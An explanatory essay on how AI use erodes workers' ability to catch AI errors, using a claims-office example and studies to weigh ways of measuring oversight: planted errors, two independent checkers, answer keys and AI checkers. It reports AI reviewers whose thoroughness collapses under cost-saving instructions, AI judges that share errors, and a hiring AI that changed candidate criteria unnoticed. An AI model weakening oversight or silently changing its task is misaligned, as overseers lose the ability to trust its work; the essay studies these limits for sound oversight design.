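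Some evidence from medicine suggests that training with AI helps. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that endoscopists who had trained with AI did better in their later examinations than those who had trained conventionally. The study was retrospective and included only six people, so one or two unusually good trainees could account for the difference.

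### Accepting a wrong answer despite having the skill

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels, once with AI and once without. On some scans, the AI had marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm. The least experienced readers rated these scans as normal in 19 of 30 readings when they worked alone and in 7 of 30 when they saw the AI's mark. The number fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and was 19 both times for very experienced readers.

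Without AI, the least experienced readers did exactly as well on these scans as the most experienced, so testing them without it would not have shown how easily a wrong suggestion could sway them. The very experienced readers may have been more willing to overrule the AI. If so, an AI that keeps newcomers from gaining experience would make them more prone to automation bias, even if they could pass the same tests as their seniors.

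The study had nine readers, too few to show that experience fully protects people, and other research suggests that it does not. Caosun and Aral summarise decades of work on aviation and medical monitoring, in which neither experience nor training reliably eliminated automation bias. The consultants who misjudged the brand case with GPT-4 also had the relevant skill, since most of their colleagues solved it without AI. How people check matters too. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* cites evidence that automation bias can get worse when checking is laborious or the AI's explanations are demanding, and that active checking can reduce complacency.

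### Which skills have to survive

Losing some skills does little harm. Many people are worse at finding their way now that they have satellite navigation, and most accept this. Shen and Tamkin expect that remembering the exact wording of commands will matter less as AI writes more code. Using a tool that does part of a task can also improve people's skills. Margondai and colleagues cite two meta-analyses, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, in which calculators improved students' operational and problem-solving skills.

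This objection is strongest where the machine almost never errs. Nobody has to check a calculator's multiplication, so being slow at multiplication does little harm. A student using a calculator still decides which sum to do, while the claims system proposes the whole decision and is wrong 4% of the time. Clerks can forget how to phrase a standard reply, but they still have to know which of two policies pays a claim.

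Three parts of expertise could matter here: doing the work, judging a finished result, and knowing which cases are deceptively hard. A retired adjuster, for example, may still be able to judge work that she could no longer do quickly. But how well someone can judge work she can no longer do depends on the error. If an AI marks a harmless vessel as an aneurysm, the person reading the scan has a specific claim to examine. If it overlooks an adenoma, the endoscopist has no mark on the screen to judge and can notice the error only by searching the bowel herself. Similarly, a clerk can check the sum in a proposed payment, but to notice that the system missed a sign of fraud, she has to read the letter as if she were deciding the case herself.

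The colonoscopy studies and the study of accountants measured how well people did the work. In colonoscopy, that is also the skill people need to notice what an AI has missed. Shen and Tamkin's quiz tested concepts, reading code and finding errors, which are close to what a checker needs, and left out writing code. The aneurysm study measured how people judge an AI's output, but not whether their judgment changed over time. The sixth step of the argument claims that people catch fewer of an AI's errors after months or years of using it, but none of these studies followed people to see whether they do.

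*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) reports three rounds of data on how people solve problems with AI. It infers from people's falling confidence in their checking that they were losing the ability to check answers, even to straightforward problems. But confidence can also fall when people become more realistic about a skill that has not changed.

There is least evidence about the skill of knowing which cases are easy to get wrong. A Brookings essay claims that today's experts know where a confident-sounding model is likely to be wrong because they trained without one. The developers who misjudged how AI affected their speed give some reason to doubt that experts know this so well. Still, an adjuster who has handled many guardians' letters knows that they are easy to get wrong, whoever decides them, and a clerk who has only approved an AI's proposals may not.

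In *Resume-ing Control* (2026), recruiters described how they used AI in hiring. Some handed tasks to it without thinking much about which ones, and one had not noticed that the AI had changed the criteria for judging candidates. The researchers regard deciding when to delegate as a separate skill that people can lose when AI structures their decisions. Other recruiters said that AI helped them learn about the jobs they were hiring for. These accounts show how skill might be lost or gained, but not how often either happens.

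### Whether workers will split into two groups

Experiments that last an hour or a few months say little about careers, so some economists have turned to models. In Caosun and Aral's model, a worker has a skill S, which can rise to a maximum of M, and uses AI for a share u of the work:

output = (1 − u) × S + (α + β × S − γ × u) × u

change in skill = κ × (M × (1 − u) − S)

The first term of the output is what the worker produces without AI, and the rest is what the AI adds. The number α is what the AI contributes regardless of who uses it, and β is how much more it contributes for each unit of the user's skill. The benefit of handing over each further task shrinks at a rate set by γ, and κ sets the speed of learning and forgetting. Over time, skill approaches M × (1 − u), where M is the most skill the person could have had and u is the share of work done with AI, so someone who uses AI for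 half the work ends up with half of M.

How workers' skills change depends largely on β. If β is above 1, skilled workers gain most from the AI. They use it more, lose some skill, and then have less reason to use it, so people with the same potential end up at the same skill level. If β is below 1, less skilled workers gain most. They use the AI more, which lowers their skill and gives them reason to use it even more.

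Caosun and Aral show that this can divide workers permanently. In their example, M is 5, α is 2.5, β is 0.3 and γ is 1. Someone who only wants the highest output today should then use AI for a share of (2.5 − 0.7 × S) / 2 of the work, where S is their skill. A worker with a skill of 1 uses AI for 90% of the work. Her skill falls towards 0.5, which leads her to use AI even more, until she has no skill left. A worker with a skill of 2.5 uses AI for about 38%. His skill rises towards 3.1, so he uses AI less, and he eventually reaches 5 and stops using it. A starting skill of 1.67 separates the workers who lose all their skill from those who reach 5.

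Such a split can occur only if the AI helps less skilled workers more and its usefulness does not fall off too quickly as they hand over more tasks. It must also be good enough for a beginner to hand over everything, but not so good that an expert would use it too. For people who look only at today's output, this means α must lie between 2γ and (1 − β) × M, or between 2 and 3.5 in the example.

The split also depends on how much people care about the future. The dividing line of 1.67 applies if they give no weight to future skill, although Caosun and Aral state a discount rate of 10% a year for the example. At that rate, a beginner with no skill who hands everything to the AI for good produces output with a present value of 15. If she works without AI, she produces less at first, but the present value of her output is 25, so a beginner who plans ahead would not hand over everything for good.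 A manager with a three-year horizon, which Caosun and Aral represent by a discount rate of 33%, would value full automation at 4.5 and practice at 3.5.

Caosun and Aral stress that managers and workers can want different things. In another of their examples, with a β of 1.3, a manager with a three-year horizon has the worker use AI for 26% of the work, and she ends up at 75% of her potential. If she were planning for a ten-year career, she would choose 14% and end up at 86%. With a β below 1, the same difference in horizon can push a worker from one side of the dividing line to the other. Caosun and Aral expect splits to be most likely in occupations where expertise takes a long time to build.

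The condition that AI helps beginners more is realistic. Shen and Tamkin cite studies of call centres, consulting, legal questions and writing in which less skilled workers gained most. In the Norwegian trial, too, only the less experienced endoscopists found more polyps with AI, but they showed no loss of skill afterwards. The model also assumes that people learn only from work they do without AI, whereas the programmers who asked their assistant for explanations seem to have learned a lot while using it. If checking or questioning an AI's work also builds skill, workers could use AI heavily without their skill falling to zero.

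*Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026) describes a second model with a similar assumption, that AI help directly replaces a worker's own effort. The predicted drop in skill therefore follows from how the model is built and is not evidence that AI has this effect. Output also falls only if unused skills fade enough that the loss outweighs what the AI adds.

### Keeping skills through practice without AI

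Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift. If that was impractical, they should practise on a simulator. A very simple one could teach how the process behaves, but training fast reactions required a realistic one. Nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so she wanted operators to learn general problem-solving strategies as well as fixed responses.

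The claims office could have its clerks decide 50 of the 1,000 monthly letters without the system. This would cost $300 a month, since the system saves $6 on each letter. If the clerks already handle the 50 letters about overlapping policies because the system does them badly, relying on those for practice would cost nothing extra, but it would cover only one kind of decision. The office could also have clerks practise on old letters whose correct decisions are known. Bainbridge argued that people develop working knowledge only through use and feedback, and these old letters provide feedback that live ones often don't.

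New clerks need more than this. *AI as Teammate* describes restoring practice as a straightforward remedy for deskilling, at least in principle, but someone who never learned the work has no skill to restore. The office could have new clerks decide each letter before they see the system's proposal. This would give them practice and make a wrong proposal less likely to sway them, but it would use up most of the time the system saves. Bainbridge mentions an experiment in which operators performed worse with computer assistance because they made the decisions anyway and then also had to check the computer.

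A rule against using AI may not be enough either. In one of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, about 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In a second, about 25% did, despite explicit warnings. These were online workers with little reason to care about learning Trio. A clerk with a pile of unanswered letters might be similarly tempted.

Practice also adds more errors as AI improves. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) treats practice as an investment. When a worker who is less accurate than the AI makes the decisions, the firm loses output now in return for skill later. If a clerk gets 93% of letters right and the system gets 96%, practice on 50 letters adds an average of 1.5 errors. If a better system gets 99% right, the same practice adds 3. The manager may well then wonder why her clerks should practise at all, but Bainbridge thought the most successful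 automated systems might need the greatest investment in training, because their operators so rarely get to practise on real failures.

No one knows how much practice is enough. Mori told Scientific American that there is "no established solution against deskilling right now". Even if there were one, a manager who expects to leave in three years would have little reason to pay for it. Caosun and Aral expect resistance from workers who could take their skills to another employer, such as software engineers in a city with many technology firms. An adjuster in a town with one insurer has less to gain by insisting on deciding letters herself.

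## Why lost expertise makes the risk hard to measure

If the staff of a claims office were losing their ability to spot wrong decisions, the manager would want to know. The figure she is most likely to watch is the number of errors they record each month, but that depends on two things at once:

recorded errors = true errors × detection rate

Suppose the AI system gets 40 of 1,000 letters wrong each month in the first year, and the staff catch 80% of those errors. Three years later, the vendor has improved the system, but the staff catch only 40% of its errors.

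| | Year one | Three years later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| True errors | 40 | 30 | −25% |
| Recorded errors | 32 | 12 | −62.5% |
| Unnoticed errors | 8 | 18 | +125% |
| Harm at $500 per unnoticed error | $4,000 | $9,000 | +125% |

The manager sees recorded errors fall by 62.5% and might reasonably cut back on checking, even though the harm has more than doubled. If she assumes her staff still catch 80% of errors, she will conclude that the system made 15 errors and that 3 reached claimants.

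More data of the same kind would not help her. Twelve recorded errors a month could come from 12 errors if checkers catch all of them, 30 if they catch 40%, or 120 if they catch 10%. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (Gadrich and Katriel, 2017) describes the same problem in factory goods. If an item has λ defects on average and an inspector notices each one with probability p, the inspector will count an average of λ × p defects per item. Under the paper's model, every pair of values with the same product gives the same pattern of counts, so even an endless record could not show which pair is correct.

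The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, tells organisations in *Human review* to log each time a person overrides an AI's decision. These logs have other uses, but they are an ambiguous measure of lost expertise, because a fall in overrides can mean either that the system has improved or that the reviewers have got worse.

The seventh step of the argument, that nobody can measure the automation risk from the record, is therefore correct when the record contains only the errors people noticed. The office can still measure the risk in other ways, as long as someone knows the right answers.

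### Planting errors

An adjuster can take 50 old letters whose correct decisions she knows, write a wrong proposal for each, and mix them into the ordinary work. If the staff catch 20 of the 50, their detection rate is 40%, and the 12 errors they recorded that month imply about 30 in all. This estimate is rough because, with only 50 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from about 28% to 54%, so the true total could be anywhere from 22 to 43.

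Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, recommend this method where natural errors are too rare to test people on. They add that the test must count false alarms, because a clerk who objected to every proposal would catch every error. A standard measure from signal detection theory combines the two:

d′ = z(share of errors caught) − z(share of correct proposals rejected)

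The function z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 80% becomes 0.84. If the clerks wrongly reject 5% of correct proposals throughout, their d′ falls from 2.49 in year one to 1.39 three years later. If they then grew more suspicious and rejected 20% of correct proposals, with d′ still at 1.39, they would catch 71% of the errors. Their detection rate would be almost back to its year-one level, but they would be no better at telling correct proposals from incorrect ones, and they would send back about 190 correct proposals a month.

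According to Gan and Gan, a test with 100 wrong and 100 correct cases measures d′ with a standard error of about 0.25. Two such tests would detect a fall from 2.49 to 1.39, but they could easily miss a small decline from one year to the next.

The test's main weakness is that whoever plants the errors has to know what realistic ones look like. Suppose the staff catch 80% of wrong sums but only 10% of wrongly refused claims from guardians. If the adjuster plants 30 wrong sums and 20 wrong refusals, the staff catch 26 of the 50, or 52%. If the system's real errors are 6 wrong sums and 24 wrong refusals, the staff catch about 7 of the 30, or 24%. An experienced adjuster would plant many wrong refusals. Someone who has only ever approved proposals might plant misspelt names instead, and the test would then get easier as the office lost its expertise.

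The clerks' own confidence is not a reliable measure of the risk. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw a coding agent that produced correct work, visible failures or hidden defects. They were often highly confident even when they missed the hidden defects, in some cases because they had run generic checks that could not reveal them. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues designed a display that showed an agent's assumptions and the requirements of its task. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but their accuracy hardly changed.

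The results of a small test are also easy to overrate. In *We Fixed the Scorer First*, Kwon (2026) tested an AI code-review system by planting defects, and ran each of eight cases three times. Two results looked significant when Kwon treated the 24 runs as independent, with p-values of 0.017 and 0.019. The p-values rose to 0.0625 and 0.109 when the analysis allowed for the repeated cases. Similarly, if six clerks each read the same eight planted letters, their 48 readings are not 48 independent pieces of evidence about the errors they miss.

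Some organisations already use the method, mostly to test automatic reviewers. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that Apollo Research, a testing organisation, has planted failures in records of AI agents' work to see what Anthropic's and OpenAI's automatic reviewers miss. It argues that AI companies should also measure how many problems their human reviewers miss. The ICO lists "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information as one option for testing human reviewers of AI decisions.

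### Comparing two checkers

The office can also estimate its true errors without planting any. Two clerks check the same 1,000 proposals without conferring. One finds 20 errors, the other finds 15, and 10 errors are on both lists. Since the first clerk found 10 of the second clerk's 15, she seems to catch about two-thirds of all errors. If her 20 are two-thirds of the total, there are 30:

true errors ≈ (first clerk's errors × second clerk's errors) / errors on both lists = 20 × 15 / 10 = 30

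Together they found 25, so about 5 remain. Ecologists use this calculation, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations by marking the animals in one catch and counting how many marked ones turn up in the next. Gadrich and Katriel show that two independent inspectors are enough to estimate the number of defects and both detection rates, even if nobody can tell which defects both inspectors found.

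The estimate depends heavily on the clerks finding errors independently. Suppose a court ruling has changed the correct decision on 20 further letters, and neither clerk has heard of it. There are now 50 errors, but the clerks' lists stay the same, so the estimate is still 30. Clerks who learned the work from the same AI system probably share many such gaps in their knowledge.

The estimate can also be too high if one clerk concentrates on sums and the other on policy terms, because their lists will have little in common even if together they have found nearly every error. *Context Engineering* (2026), a practitioner's account of working with AI, describes an extreme case in which the tool that had built a piece of work caught almost none of the work's false citations and arithmetic errors, while a separate auditing tool caught almost all of them. If no error appears on both lists, the formula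 divides by zero. False alarms that only one clerk raises also push the estimate up, so an adjuster has to confirm that the errors on each list are real.

### When a sample contains no errors

Suppose an adjuster decides 300 randomly chosen letters herself and finds that the system got all of them right. If the system's true error rate were 1%, the chance of drawing 300 letters without an error would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The manager can be 95% confident, then, that the rate is below about 1%. As a rule of thumb, this upper limit is 3 divided by the number of letters, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take 3,000 letters without an error.

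This works only if the adjuster would have noticed an error. If she notices 40% of errors, her clean sample limits the errors she would notice to 1% of letters, but total errors could be as high as 2.5%. That would be up to 25 errors a month instead of 10. The sample sets no limit on the kinds of error she never notices, such as those caused by a ruling she has not heard of.

### Faulty answer keys

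All of these methods need correct answers at some point, and even experts with plenty of time get answers wrong. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted. On 12 June 2026 its publisher, Epoch AI, released a new version that dealt with errors in 42% of the problems. According to the change log in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, Epoch corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed another 12. The share of AI answers that Epoch had marked wrongly may differ from 42%, because it depends on how each model did on those problems.

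SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming tasks, each with tests that determine whether a solution passes. Three software engineers independently reviewed each task before OpenAI released the set. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a later audit of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each of these tasks, and they found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 82 of them (59.4%). Those 82 tasks are 16.4% of the full set, but the share of faulty tasks in the full set may be higher because the audit did not cover the other 362. It is probably well below 59.4%, though, because OpenAI audited tasks that o3 had trouble with, and faulty tests can make a model fail.

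The most common fault was a test that required details the task had not mentioned, such as a specific function name, so correct solutions failed. OpenAI also found that the models it tested had seen some of the tasks or solutions in training, which can make a system look better than it is. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. According to the website NeuronFeed, OpenAI later found serious faults in about 30% of its 731 public tasks also.

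An ordinary claims letter is easier than a research-level mathematics problem, so an insurer's answer key should contain fewer mistakes. But those mistakes matter more as the AI system improves. Suppose the system is wrong on 3% of letters and the key is independently wrong on 5%. The two will disagree on about 8% of letters, and nearly two-thirds of the system's apparent errors will be mistakes in the key. An adjuster can sort these out by rechecking each disagreement, but she won't find the letters on which the system and the key make the same mistake.

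### Waiting for outcomes

People can notice some errors without an expert's help. A user can tell that something is wrong when a program crashes, and a shop that uses AI to predict next week's sales can check the prediction a week later. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) scored AI forecasts on 568 questions by comparing them with what happened. For work like this, the office could lose all its experts and still know the AI's error rate.

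The reply is weaker when feedback comes late. An adenoma that an endoscopist misses may take years to become a cancer, if it ever does. By then the clinic may have replaced its AI system several times. Software tests produce results in minutes, but they check only what they cover, and someone has to write good ones.

The claims office also hears about errors from only some of the people affected. Overpaid claimants rarely complain, and a guardian who believes that the refusal was correct will not appeal. Suppose that of the 18 unnoticed errors a month, 12 give claimants too little and 6 give them too much. If a third of the underpaid claimants appeal, the office learns of 4 of the 18 errors. If each appeal takes six months, the office sends out another 108 wrong decisions before it gets the first results. The appeals also reveal errors only if someone can decide them correctly.

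Appeals have one advantage over the staff's own records because they rise when more errors reach claimants. At the same rates, the office would lose about 21 appeals a year if 8 errors a month reached claimants, and about 48 if 18 did. If recorded errors fell while successful appeals doubled, a manager would have good reason to test her checkers, though she would have to rule out other causes, such as claimants using AI to write more appeals.

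*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies track defects in random samples of AI-generated work and how long each one took to find. The delays would help a manager interpret recent figures. If half of all errors take more than six months to find, the defect count for the latest six months will always be too low.

### Letting another AI check

If people can no longer check the system, another AI might be able to, and the case for this is better than it was a few years ago. In May 2026 Epoch announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that it believed most of the flags were valid. Expert mathematicians had written and vetted the problems without catching these errors. Epoch still planned a thorough human review before releasing corrected scores.

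A second AI is most useful if it makes different mistakes from the first. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes on multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models in one collection, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. Among 349 models in another, the figures were 42% and about 13%. More accurate models agreed more often on their wrong answers, even if they came from different companies. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it overrated weaker models because it marked an answer correct whenever it would have made the same mistake.

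Those models are old, but newer ones share errors too. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had AI judges choose the better of two responses and compared their choices with reference answers. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 91 to 93% of the time, but they made the same errors together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.56. Hossain and colleagues convert such figures into an equivalent number of independent judges:

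independent judges = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. With a ρ of 0.56, the three leading models are equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. Ten judges based on smaller open models, with a ρ of 0.21, are equivalent to about 3.5. Adding five of the small-model judges to six leading ones doubled the equivalent number from 1.9 to 3.8. But a more varied panel is not always more accurate. The mixed group's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models.

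Faulty answer keys may explain some of this. If a reference answer is wrong, good judges will all disagree with it and appear to share an error. For judges that are right 92% of the time, a few percent of wrong reference answers would account for a large part of their apparent errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that two kinds of AI judge also made largely the same mistakes, and lists disagreement among human raters as one possible cause. Questions with known outcomes avoid this problem. On the 568 forecasting questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini still had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 that earlier research typically found for people.

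A second AI can reduce the harm even if its errors are correlated with the first system's. Suppose it decides all 1,000 letters, also gets 30 wrong, and the staff look into every disagreement. The two systems would share about one error if their errors were independent, but about 17 if the correlation were 0.56. If they also make the same wrong decision on those 17 letters, the comparison exposes only 13 of the first system's 30 errors. But if the second AI catches the same share of the errors staff miss as of the other errors, it would catch about 8 of the 18 that staff now miss. That would leave about 10, close to the 8 missed in year one.

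The same comparison is a much less reliable way to measure the risk. A manager who took agreement between the two AIs as proof that they were right would count 13 errors and overlook 17. To correct for this, she needs to know how often both systems are wrong together, which requires a set of letters with trustworthy answers. Kim and colleagues recommend checking AI judges against such a set, as do Hossain and colleagues.

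An AI's detection rate also depends on how much checking it does. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a Claude model reviewed AI drafts based on company accounts, in which the researcher had planted errors. When it could look up only one line of the accounts, it caught a third of the errors. When it could look up more, it checked either nothing or everything in almost every review, and it switched between the two near the point where the costs stated in its instructions made checking worthwhile. A vendor that changed those instructions to save money could therefore cause a model that had checked thoroughly to approve everything.

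Relying on an AI checker may also speed up the loss of human skill. Gan and Gan model an organisation that weighs the cost of keeping staff in practice against the harm from missed errors. In their simulated example, a better automatic checker raises detection from 86.8% to 99.3% while it works, which leaves the organisation so little reason to keep its staff in practice that it stops. When the checker fails, the staff catch 21.5% of errors, compared with 75% in an organisation that had the weaker checker. The gap shrinks to 6 percentage points after ten periods of retraining. Gan and Gan note that the better checker still lowers the organisation's expected costs overall, but the loss of skill matters most where a month of missed errors would do lasting damage.

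### What to set up while the experts are still there

An office that still has good adjusters can prepare a set of letters with known answers. Two adjusters decide 300 letters separately, without seeing the system's proposals, and settle their disagreements. They also write down how likely the system is to get each letter right before it runs on them. Kwon likewise sealed four predictions before the code-review test, and two were wrong.

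The manager can run every new version of the system on these letters and repeat the predictions and a planted-error test at the same time. She should run each version more than once. In *Beyond accuracy*, Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026) asked 12 AI models to extract details about 60 exam questions in three separate runs. Three of the models failed completely on one or two runs but were perfect on the runs they completed. A single test could easily have missed these failures.

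The answered letters are needed to measure how often the system errs, and the planted errors to measure how often the staff notice errors. At an error rate of 3%, 300 letters would contain about nine errors, far too few to measure a detection rate. The 300 letters would also give only a rough estimate of the system's error rate, since nine errors in 300 fit any true rate from about 1.4% to 5.7%.

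The costs below assume, as before, that deciding a letter takes 15 minutes at $40 an hour and that checking a proposal costs $4. They also assume that an adjuster needs half an hour to write a realistic wrong proposal.

| Measure | Work | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | Write and check 50 wrong proposals | $1,200 |
| Two checkers | Check one month's 1,000 letters a second time | $4,000 |
| Letters with known answers | Two adjusters decide 300 letters each | $6,000 |
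| Retest after an update | Re-examine about 20 disagreements | $200 |

By the third year after the first, unnoticed errors cost this office $9,000 a month. If a $1,200 test led the office to restore its detection rate to 80%, unnoticed errors would fall from 18 to 6 a month, saving $6,000 a month before the cost of retraining. An office with 100 letters a month would pay the same for the test but lose only $900 a month to unnoticed errors, so small organisations might have to share a set of test letters.

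How much checking an office has to pay for depends partly on which AI system it uses. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To make the results equally reliable, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. For an office handling 1,000 letters a month, that difference would mean reviewing 96 more letters each month.

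The programme for operators of US nuclear reactors, which Gan and Gan describe, comes closest to a full programme of this kind. To keep an active licence, an operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every quarter. Anyone who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning, and every operator takes an operating test each year. Aviation has been less thorough. US regulators encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often, but in 2016 a government auditor found that the regulators were poorly placed to tell how often pilots did so.

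There is much less evidence from offices that use AI. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) observes that much research on human oversight relies on artificial checking tasks. Organisations told the ICO that a key challenge was showing that their human reviewers did more than rubber-stamp decisions, and a planted-error test would provide direct evidence of that. An opinion piece from the World Economic Forum, *The oversight paradox*, argues that rules should require a demonstrated ability to override the AI. Gan and Gan propose a trial in which teams receive an AI checker in random order and researchers repeatedly test the staff without it. Such a trial could show whether using the checker makes people worse at catching errors, which existing studies of deskilling leave open.

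A set of answered letters slowly goes out of date. New policies and court rulings make some answers wrong, and if the vendor trains on the letters, the system may do better on them than on new ones. Someone therefore has to keep replacing the letters, which takes the same expertise as writing the first set.

The office also has to act before its experts are gone. Gan and Gan give an example in which an organisation loses a tenth of its checking ability each period and new training takes four periods to have any effect. To stay above its minimum until then, it has to begin training while its ability is still about 1.37 times that minimum (1/0.9³). At the same rates, if the office began training only when its adjusters' ability had fallen to the minimum, that ability would drop to 73% of the minimum before the first new adjuster could help.
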